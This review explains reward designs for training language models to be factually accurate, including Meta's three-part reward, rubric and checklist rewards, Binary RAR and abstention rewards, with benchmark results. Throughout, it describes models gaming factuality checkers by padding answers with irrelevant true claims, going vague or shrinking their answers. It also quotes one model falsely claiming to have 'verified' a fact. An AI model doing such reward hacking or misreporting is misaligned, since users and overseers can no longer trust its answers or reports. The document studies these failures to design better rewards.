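An answer can also score higher on accuracy by saying less. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing carefully which preference pairs to train on, without changing DPO itself. The model summarises a patient's hospital stay from the medical record, so the facts are in the prompt and it doesn't have to recall them.

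Their claim checker is weak. When it confidently flags a claim as contradicting the record, it is right only about 29% of the time. A summary with five flagged claims is still probably worse than one with none, so Liu and colleagues use the checker only to find pairs with a large difference. They sample eight summaries per prompt and score each one, with points for supported claims and for covering enough material, and deductions for contradictions, repetition and filler. They keep a pair only if

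- the better summary scores at least two points more,
- the two differ by no more than six claims,
- the better one has at most two apparent contradictions, no more than one of them a confident flag, and
- the worse one has at least one confident flag.

This left 1,513 pairs, in which the better summaries averaged 0.5 apparent contradictions and the worse ones 4.8. After Llama-3.1 8B was trained on these pairs, the share of its claims that contradicted the record fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the checker used in training, and from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o. Its summaries also became longer and contained more supported claims. Two researchers compared summaries without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's for accuracy in 56 of 100 judgements and the starting model's in 18.

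Liu and colleagues also trained models on pairs chosen without the rules on coverage, length and repetition. By the checker's count, the accuracy gap within these pairs was even larger, but the resulting models repeated themselves about five times as much. GPT-4o labeled 8.6% of their claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% under the full rules. The method helped much less on summaries for 1,000 patients from a later dataset, where the share of claims GPT-4o labeled as contradicted fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

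## Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together: Meta's factual reasoning model

FactTune, FLAME and their successors use the claim checker offline, on answers the model wrote before each round of training. In online training, the checker's score is the reward, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits that make the answers less useful.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) designed a reward meant to prevent this. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They train a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, because they had found that existing reasoning models make more factual errors than similar models that answer directly.

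### Why a claim checker is not enough

A model can reach full precision by stating only one safe fact. Chen and colleagues report that optimising only for factuality can produce much shorter, less detailed answers.

Rewarding the number of supported claims as well reduces the incentive to give short answers, but it can also reward irrelevant claims. VeriScore, the checker, tests whether each claim is true but not whether it helps answer the question, so a model that replied to every prompt with the same accurate Wikipedia article would score very well.

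In Meta's early experiments, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but a reader would have learned almost nothing about Wildes, who defended John Lennon against deportation.

### The three-part reward

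If the checker finds *T* claims in an answer and *S* of them have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

*W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An output that fails to separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead. The checker and the judge read only the answer, so a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward unless it carries over into the answer.

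The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that the added 1 also makes a longer answer score higher at equal precision. One true claim out of one earns 0.50, ten out of ten earn 0.91, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. A model therefore can't get the full reward for a single safe fact, even when λ is zero.

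The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds about six times as much reward as going from 45 to 50. The term also gives the model more incentive to include claims that may not be supported. Suppose an answer has 16 supported claims out of 20. Without the detail term, adding another claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 76% chance of being supported. With λ at 0.1, the threshold falls to 68%.

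The third term covers relevance and general quality. The judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It first writes its own reference answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the new one is better. It is instructed not to favour an answer for its length and not to check any facts, which the checker does instead.

To see how the weights matter, suppose that an on-topic answer has 16 of its 20 claims supported and the judge prefers it to the reference. An off-topic answer has all 50 of its claims supported, but the judge rejects it. The weights in this example are invented, with λ set to 0.1.

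| | On-topic, 16 of 20 | Off-topic, 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Detail term | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Total if μ = 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Total if μ = 1 | 2.05 | 1.37 |

With μ at 0.3 the off-topic answer narrowly wins, and with μ at 1 it loses clearly.

Chen and colleagues used a much smaller μ of 0.1 and tried λ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Their main model uses a λ of 0, so its reward has no separate detail term. With those weights, the off-topic answer would still score higher, at 0.98 to 0.86. The small μ probably works because training compares only answers the model produces, and a model that starts out answering the question rarely produces fifty perfect claims about something else. A bonus of 0.1 can determine which of two similarly precise answers scores higher, which may be enough to stop the model from gradually drifting off topic.

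### Training data and a faster checker

The researchers first tried to find fact-seeking questions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but a language model couldn't identify them reliably. They instead had Llama 4 write new questions, giving it real user prompts and fact-seeking questions as examples. The new questions cover topics such as how saltwater barriers protect freshwater aquifers and how OLED and QLED displays differ. Of about 7,000 prompts, the researchers used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

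For the supervised stage, the researchers had the starting model write ten answers to each prompt and used the one with the highest precision as the training example. To get suitable reasoning, they showed the model two examples they had written by hand. In one, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the reasoning leaves open whether two or six people died at an earlier demonstration and settles on mentioning only "multiple casualties". This showed the model from the beginning that it could replace a doubtful detail with a vaguer statement.

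They also trained a DPO model for comparison. For each of the 4,000 reinforcement learning prompts, they sampled ten answers and took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the difference exceeded ten points and the lengths were within about 10% of each other. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without the length rule DPO would learn to write short answers. About 3,700 prompts yielded a suitable pair.

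The online stage starts from the SFT model and uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This means a single mistaken verdict does less harm when the answers in a group are about equally accurate. Each group has four answers, and training passes through the prompts once.

That still means checking about 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore takes around two minutes per answer, mostly because it works through sentences, searches and verdicts in sequence. Checking the answers one after another would take 22 days. Chen and colleagues send all the sentences of an answer to the extracting model at once, run the Google searches in parallel, and judge the claims in parallel too. This cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours for the whole set. To reach this speed, the checker ran on 32 H100 GPUs, as many as the training itself used. Another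 eight generated the answers.

### Results on six benchmarks

The evaluation used the original VeriScore, with different language models from those in the fast version. GPT-4o also compared each of the trained model's answers with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The table gives factual precision followed by the number of supported claims per answer.

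| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (questions about specific things) | 60.0% / 36.8 | 75.1% / 26.2 | 79.7% / 32.4 | 79.4% / 37.2 |
| FAVA (information-seeking queries) | 48.3% / 30.7 | 62.1% / 18.5 | 70.5% / 26.6 | 70.3% / 30.8 |
| AlpacaFact (factual user instructions) | 60.2% / 30.7 | 70.1% / 22.9 | 79.2% / 33.9 | 79.7% / 36.9 |
| Biography | 25.9% / 10.3 | 36.5% / 8.9 | 46.6% / 12.1 | 47.1% / 14.8 |
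| Factory-Hard (difficult prompts checked by people) | 22.2% / 7.8 | 26.6% / 7.1 | 50.9% / 16.4 | 54.8% / 20.2 |
| FactBench-Hard (difficult prompts from real chats) | 53.3% / 28.3 | 65.1% / 21.3 | 79.7% / 33.0 | 77.1% / 34.3 |
| **Average** | 45.0% / 23.5 | 55.9% / 17.5 | 67.8% / 25.7 | 68.1% / 29.0 |
| **Average win rate** | – | 51.0% | 37.8% | 54.4% |

On average, online training lowered the hallucination rate (the share of claims the checker marks as wrong) by 23.1 points and raised the number of supported claims by 23%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

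DPO reached almost the same precision as online training, which did better mainly on detail and win rate. But the two methods also had different goals, since the DPO pairs were chosen for precision, not relevance. An online run rewarded only for precision is a fairer comparison. It reached 69.7% precision, with 30.0 supported claims and a 43.5% win rate. Judging by this run, online training accounts for about 6 points of the 17-point gap between DPO's win rate and the main model's, and the relevance term accounts for the other 11.

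The trained model's precision rose most on Factory-Hard, but that gain is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, had a precision of 22.3% on this benchmark and gave 10.9 supported claims per answer. The trained model has eight billion parameters and answers from memory, so it is unlikely to know more than DeepSeek-V3 about obscure subjects. It more probably learned to choose safer and more general claims. Its win rate on Factory-Hard was 47.1%, the only benchmark where it fell below half.

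Sample answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both benefits and drawbacks of the training. The starting model's answer included a named founder, an exact number of emergency visits, and the claim that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer omitted all three and correctly added that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736. It also repeated the street address and padded several points with remarks about their significance. The trained model's reasoning contains a claim that it has "verified" the address before, although the model cannot look anything up.

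Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer. The automated checks in training and evaluation used different language models but the same procedure for extracting claims and searching for evidence, so the trained model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that both checks share.

Other groups have had mixed results with the approach. *Only Say What You Know* includes baseline runs with a VeriScore reward. Average F1 over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for two smaller Qwen3 models. Amatya and colleagues re-ran the method with a tenth of the training steps and did not reproduce the published gains.

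### What each term contributes

Chen and colleagues trained further models with different terms in the reward. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
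| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail had the best precision and made far more supported claims than the starting model, but its answers lost 63% of the comparisons. The researchers found many general statements in its answers that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone who measured only precision and detail would have chosen this model.

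Adding the relevance term lowers precision by less than two points and raises the win rate by 11 points. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because with λ at 0.1 the win rate again falls below half, while the model gives 88% more supported claims than the starting model. Unsupported claims also rise to 17.0, as expected if the detail term leads the model to include claims in which it has less confidence.

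Every run produced more supported claims than the starting model, even the one that rewarded only precision. In that run, total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer, but only because there were fewer unsupported ones. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped increase supported claims. The SFT stage may also have helped, since it had already cut them to 17.5 per answer and left room for growth. Rewards that punish any error provide clearer evidence of shrinkage.

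### Specifying which facts an answer should contain

The precision and detail terms both give a trivial fact the same credit as a central one. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a rubric for each question, which lists the points a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and a third model merges the two into at most 25 points, marking each as required or optional.

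If an answer covers *r* of *R* required points and *o* of *O* optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if any required point is missing} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o}{O} & \text{if none is missing} \end{cases}$$

If the rubric has no optional points, an answer that covers every required point scores 0.8. With ten required points and five optional ones, an answer that covers eight required points and every optional one scores 0.64, while an answer that covers all the required points and two optional ones scores 0.88. Facts about immigration law would add nothing to the score unless the rubric for Leon Wildes included them.

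The full reward is 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W*. *W* is again a judge's preference for the answer over a reference answer. *G* is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one bad sentence loses as much reward as an answer with twenty. Wang and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Meta's reward, with λ and μ both at 0.1, but they replaced its precision term with the all-or-nothing *G*, so they did not test the original directly.

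They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. "Grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "claims" is the number of factual sentences, true or false.

| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
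| *G* only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Meta's reward, adapted | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| *G* and *C* | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| *G*, *C* and *W* | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |
| *C* only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |

Rewarding *G* alone made the answers shorter. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became so short within a few training steps that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Models rewarded for coverage alone made about twice as many claims as the starting models, and fewer of their answers were free of errors.

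Training with *G* alone also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with factual accuracy. On creative-writing prompts, it lowered Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the full reward raised it to 29.2% and coverage alone raised it to 37.6%. Only the full reward improved both grounding and creative writing for both models.

Coverage improved most when the prompt included a source document, and results were much weaker without one. After training with the full reward, every biography Qwen wrote from memory contained at least one unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' limited knowledge of the people described, which this training doesn't change. A rubric written by stronger models can include facts that the model being trained has never learned, and rewarding the model for covering them gives it an incentive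 to guess.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method from the Chinese company Baidu that avoids this by building each checklist from the starting model's own answers. The starting model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, form a checklist of about eleven facts. Since the model has already stated each fact at least once, the checklist contains nothing beyond the model's knowledge.

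During training, a small model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three main parts:

- **Recall** is the share of all the items that the answer states correctly.
- **Precision** is the share of correct items among those the answer either states correctly or contradicts.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score that another model gives to all the claims in the answer, including those that are not on the checklist.

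The truthfulness model is a copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Li and colleagues left out claims with inconclusive evidence, which VeriScore would have counted as unsupported. The 14-billion-parameter version classified 83% of the claims correctly on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

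None of this requires a search during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The advantage over Meta's parallel checker would presumably be smaller. When Li and colleagues ran VeriScore in parallel as well, it took 10.9 seconds per answer, compared with 2.0 for their own reward.

One of the baselines for KLCF rewards both the FActScore and the number of claims, which resembles Meta's reward without the relevance term. The table compares the two on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Recall is measured against 64 claims on LongFact and 32 on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages.

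| Reward | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: win rate | LongWiki: precision | LongWiki: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.0% | 40.3% | – | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% | 64.7% | 47.2% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 56.8% | 61.6% |
| KLCF | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |

KLCF beat the simpler reward on every measure here, but only by one to five points on precision and recall. Most of the gain in recall came from rewarding quantity in some form. On Factory-Hard, the simpler reward had a higher F1 score, 24.7% compared with 24.2%.

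KLCF also needs both the checklist and the truthfulness score. In runs that started from a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model, the checklist terms alone raised recall on LongFact from 61% to 73% but slightly lowered precision. The truthfulness score alone raised precision on LongWiki from 44% to 72% but cut recall from 66% to 37%. True but irrelevant claims can still raise the truthfulness score, which averages over everything in the answer, but they don't improve recall. The checklist contains only what the starting model said in eight attempts, so KLCF can't teach the model new facts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

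## A pass-or-fail reward from retrieved documents: Binary RAR

Meta's reward gives partial credit, so an answer with 16 of its 20 claims supported earns more than one with 12. Chen, Asai and colleagues, a separate group, give no partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, posted in October 2025 and presented in a later version at ICML in 2026. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

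### Computing the reward

The prompts come from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations in which Meta's researchers had struggled to find fact-seeking questions. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select the prompts with checkable content. Computing the reward takes three steps.

1. Before training, a program searches Google for each prompt and stores up to ten relevant web pages. Prompts with fewer than three reliable pages drop out.
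2. During training, BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords, selects eight passages of 512 tokens each from the stored pages.
3. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reads the prompt, the passages and the whole answer, and gives a single verdict.

The verifier's instructions list wrong dates, names, causes and attributions as errors. Omissions and reasonable inferences don't count against an answer.

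A typical run has 2,000 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight answers per prompt, so there are 256,000 answers to check. For an answer with 30 claims, a claim checker would have to extract the claims and judge all 30, while Binary RAR needs one call and no new web search. The drawback is that about 4,000 tokens of evidence have to cover everything the answer asserts.

### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

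Binary RAR penalizes a claim only if the evidence conflicts with it, whereas VeriScore gives credit only to claims that the evidence confirms. Suppose a model makes up the claims that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 and learned to swim at nine. If the retrieved passages give his birth year as 1955, the first claim fails under either method. The passages probably don't mention swimming, so VeriScore would mark the second claim as unsupported, but Binary RAR wouldn't penalize it. For the same reason, Binary RAR doesn't penalize true details that the search missed.

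The two tests disagree about a large share of claims. In the VeriScore paper's manual check, 55% of claims were supported and only 2.8% were contradicted. At those rates, if claims were independent, 57% of answers with 20 claims would contain no contradicted claim, but only about one in 156,000 would have all 20 claims supported. A model would almost never earn a pass-or-fail reward that required every claim to be supported, so testing only for contradictions is part of what makes the binary design workable.

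The leniency also leaves a loophole, since a model could replace falsehoods that the documents contradict with falsehoods that they don't address. The published results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, because the error rate on long answers fell substantially even under the stricter test, which counted every unsupported claim as an error.

### The pressure to say less

An answer with a single contradiction gets no reward, so longer answers are riskier. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, 20 independent claims will all be correct about 36% of the time, and 50 will all be correct about 8%. Adding a claim can never raise the chance of passing, and an answer that asserts nothing always passes.

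The drift penalty limits how far training changes the model. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). When the reward *r* can only be 0 or 1, every error-free answer gets the same multiplier. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one error-free answer as another, the ideal trained model still is. In the later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues claim this property for their method, saying that training makes answers with errors less probable and preserves the distribution of the others.

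A continuous reward does not have this property. With β at 0.003, a five-point difference in precision would multiply the odds of the more precise answer over the other by about 17 million, so the ideal solution shifts heavily towards answers that score even slightly higher.

However, preserving the distribution of clean answers doesn't preserve answer length. For example, if a model writes 20 claims half the time and 50 claims the other half, with 95% accuracy per claim, 82% of its clean answers are short. The ideal trained model would therefore write short answers 82% of the time.

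The strength of the penalty also mattered more than the theory implies. With β at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, while at 0.003 its answers stayed informative. In the ideal solution, either value would remove practically every answer with an error and keep the relative probabilities of the error-free answers the same, so the two runs should have been almost identical. The guarantee therefore applies to a solution that real training may not reach. Training uses small samples, and a weak penalty probably does too little to correct the model once its answers start getting shorter.

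With the stronger penalty, claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly left out unsupported claims, which fell from about 21 to 5.

### Results on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with SFT and DPO on answers chosen for their VeriScore, and with online training that used VeriScore itself as the reward. They tested long answers on biographies and on WildHallucinations, which asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims without support. PopQA has short questions about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The hallucination rate for these two tests is the share of questions answered wrongly. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, corrected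 for length.

| | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 81.9% | 50.5% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 41.7% |
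| SFT | 78.9% | 48.7% | 83.8% | 54.7% | 41.2% |
| DPO | 73.4% | 43.9% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 39.6% |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 38.4% |
| Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 43.0% |

For Qwen3-8B on long answers, the paper gives a starting rate of 76.2% on biographies alone and 61.9% averaged over the two long-form sets. The headline reduction of 39.3% is in this average, which fell to 37.5%. On short questions, the average fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

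Much of the improvement over DPO comes from training online. On long answers from Qwen3-8B, the average hallucination rate was 53.4% with DPO, 40.6% with online training on VeriScore and 37.5% with Binary RAR, so switching the reward from VeriScore to Binary RAR accounts for only about three points. All of that gain was on biographies, since the two rewards did almost equally well on WildHallucinations. For the smaller model, switching the reward lowered the rate by nine points.

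The binary reward's advantage is clearer in answer quality. Relative to the starting model, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell by about 1.5% with Binary RAR and by about 23% with the VeriScore reward, even though the researchers stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit this kind of damage. Across ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with Binary RAR and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. The smaller model's average fell by half a point with Binary RAR.

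On short questions, the model earned the reward for either answering correctly or saying that it didn't know. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the PopQA questions. The published figures imply that the share it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%, while the share it answered wrongly fell by 44 percentage points, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, which suggests that it hadn't forgotten anything. A model that always declined would also have earned full reward, but the drift penalty again discourages this.

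Chen and colleagues also trained on a judge model's general rating of each answer. This raised the average hallucination rate on long answers to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

### Whether a binary reward is harder to exploit

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can exploit a continuous reward by adding true but irrelevant claims or making its claims more general, and that a binary reward is more robust. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes the first trick as diluting the error rate. If two of an answer's ten claims are wrong, adding ten trivial true ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. The padded answer still scores 0 under Binary RAR.

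The argument is weaker for vague statements. "He was born in the 1950s" is harder to contradict than "He was born in 1951", so Binary RAR gives a model an incentive to prefer it when the exact year is in doubt. But once an answer has no errors, making it vaguer can't raise its reward. Under a continuous reward that counts unsupported claims, vaguer wording can keep raising the score even when the answer's only fault is that a search missed some of its details.

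To find out which part of the design mattered, the researchers trained with three variants:

- a binary reward that gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5,
- a continuous reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and
- a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier.

All three variants reduced the quality of the answers. The model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles when the verifier gave ratings, and it drifted towards less relevant statements when the reward counted uncontradicted claims. So neither a binary score nor the contradiction test was enough on its own. But an answer could pass under the first variant with nearly half its claims unsupported, so the experiment didn't test a reward that requires every claim to be supported.

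In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared such a reward with a continuous one, the share of claims that were supported. The continuous reward gave slightly higher accuracy per claim, a difference they thought too small to discuss at length. The binary reward also led to much shorter answers, but they had removed the drift penalty, so the binary score may not be the only cause.

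The comparison with VeriScore also leaves out a relevance term, which in Meta's experiments made up for the quality lost by rewarding precision alone. Binary RAR did better than a plain precision reward, but Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show whether it would beat Meta's full reward.

An outside test found little difference between the two kinds of reward. *Only Say What You Know* includes runs with Binary RAR as well as VeriScore, and the table gives their average F1 scores.

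| | Starting model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

A model that keeps 8.6 of its 8.8 correct claims and cuts the total from 30.0 to 13.6 should have a substantially higher F1, even though F1 also measures detail. With *K* at 20, for example, its F1 would rise from about 0.35 to 0.51. In these runs, Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1, so a gain in precision hidden by shorter answers doesn't explain the result. The paper proposes a rival method, and its prompts and checker differ from the original ones, so this isn't an exact replication. It does suggest that the original gain depends on details of the set-up.

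Binary rewards can also fail to distinguish between answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes them as two plateaus with a cliff between them. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, a method like GRPO gets no training signal from the group. With eight answers of 20 claims each and 95% accuracy per claim, this happens 3% of the time. With 50 claims each, it happens about half the time. Chen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem and didn't build DPO pairs from the binary reward, because too many prompts gave no usable contrast.

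### Rewards for staying faithful to a supplied document

When a model answers from a document in its prompt, the evidence covers most of what it should say, so a reward for full support becomes realistic. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was an early attempt to train for supported answers. The 280-billion-parameter model answered questions from search results and backed each answer with a verbatim quotation. People rated whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and DeepMind trained a reward model on their judgements. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions good enough, and 67% of its answers to more open ones. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The researchers cautioned that a supported claim can still be false, since the quoted source may be wrong.

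Wang and colleagues replaced the human raters with a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained on short and long questions together, and their data had three parts.

- Short questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and from mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. A correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.
- For long questions with a document, a language model wrote one question about each of 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens.
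- For long questions without a document, a language model turned trivia questions into open-ended ones. Only the judge saw the source pages. The researchers chose questions that one of their starting models answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all.

A long answer scored 1 if the reference material supported all its claims and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for poor formatting and up to 0.2 for thin content. A fully supported answer with little detail therefore scored 0.8, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim scored 0. The deduction for thin content is too small to encourage much detail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a thin answer with one claim has an expected score of 0.75. An answer detailed enough to avoid the deduction has a higher expected score only if the chance that all its claims are supported is above 75%, which limits it to five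 claims.

The table gives each figure before and after training. FACTS Grounding supplies a document and the other two tests don't.

| | Answers with no unsupported claim | Claims with support | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |
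| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 |

On FACTS Grounding, Qwen's supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9 per answer and MiMo's from 12.1 to 5.1. Unlike Binary RAR on biographies, this training removed much correct material. The rise on FActScore from 5.0% to 44.2% may also overstate the improvement, because an answer with no claims counts as fully supported and the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of those questions.

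On the short questions in TriviaQA, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. MiMo's training curve shows that it learned to refuse first. Its wrong answers dropped sharply within about 40 steps, and its accuracy rose mainly after that. Refusing also depended on the prompt. In another run, only half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when it should. When tested without that instruction, the model recognised no unanswerable questions.

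Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the answers from shrinking. One compared each answer with the starting model's and rewarded the more informative one. It hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge chose the shorter, more accurate answer. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. It produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

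The same group's rubric rewards from 2026 preserved more of the content on FACTS Grounding. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding full support alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 37% to 76% for the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but cut claims from 18 to 7 per answer. When they weighted support and coverage equally, 78% of answers were fully supported, with about 17 claims per answer. For Qwen3-4B, only 61% of answers were fully supported with the combined reward, compared with 81% for support alone, but they contained three times as many claims.

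## Rewarding "I don't know": TruthRL and later work

Binary RAR gave a correct short answer and "I don't know" the same reward, which favours abstaining. Most tests instead favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that pass-or-fail grading gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring rule teaches a model to guess. A penalty for wrong answers can change this. The larger the penalty, the more likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving.

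### How a reward sets a threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*c*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess is worthwhile. The threshold is 50% with *c* = 1 and 75% with *c* = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when *c* = 1 and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when *c* = 3, so the model should give it only under the smaller penalty.

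The same reasoning works for any three rewards:

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

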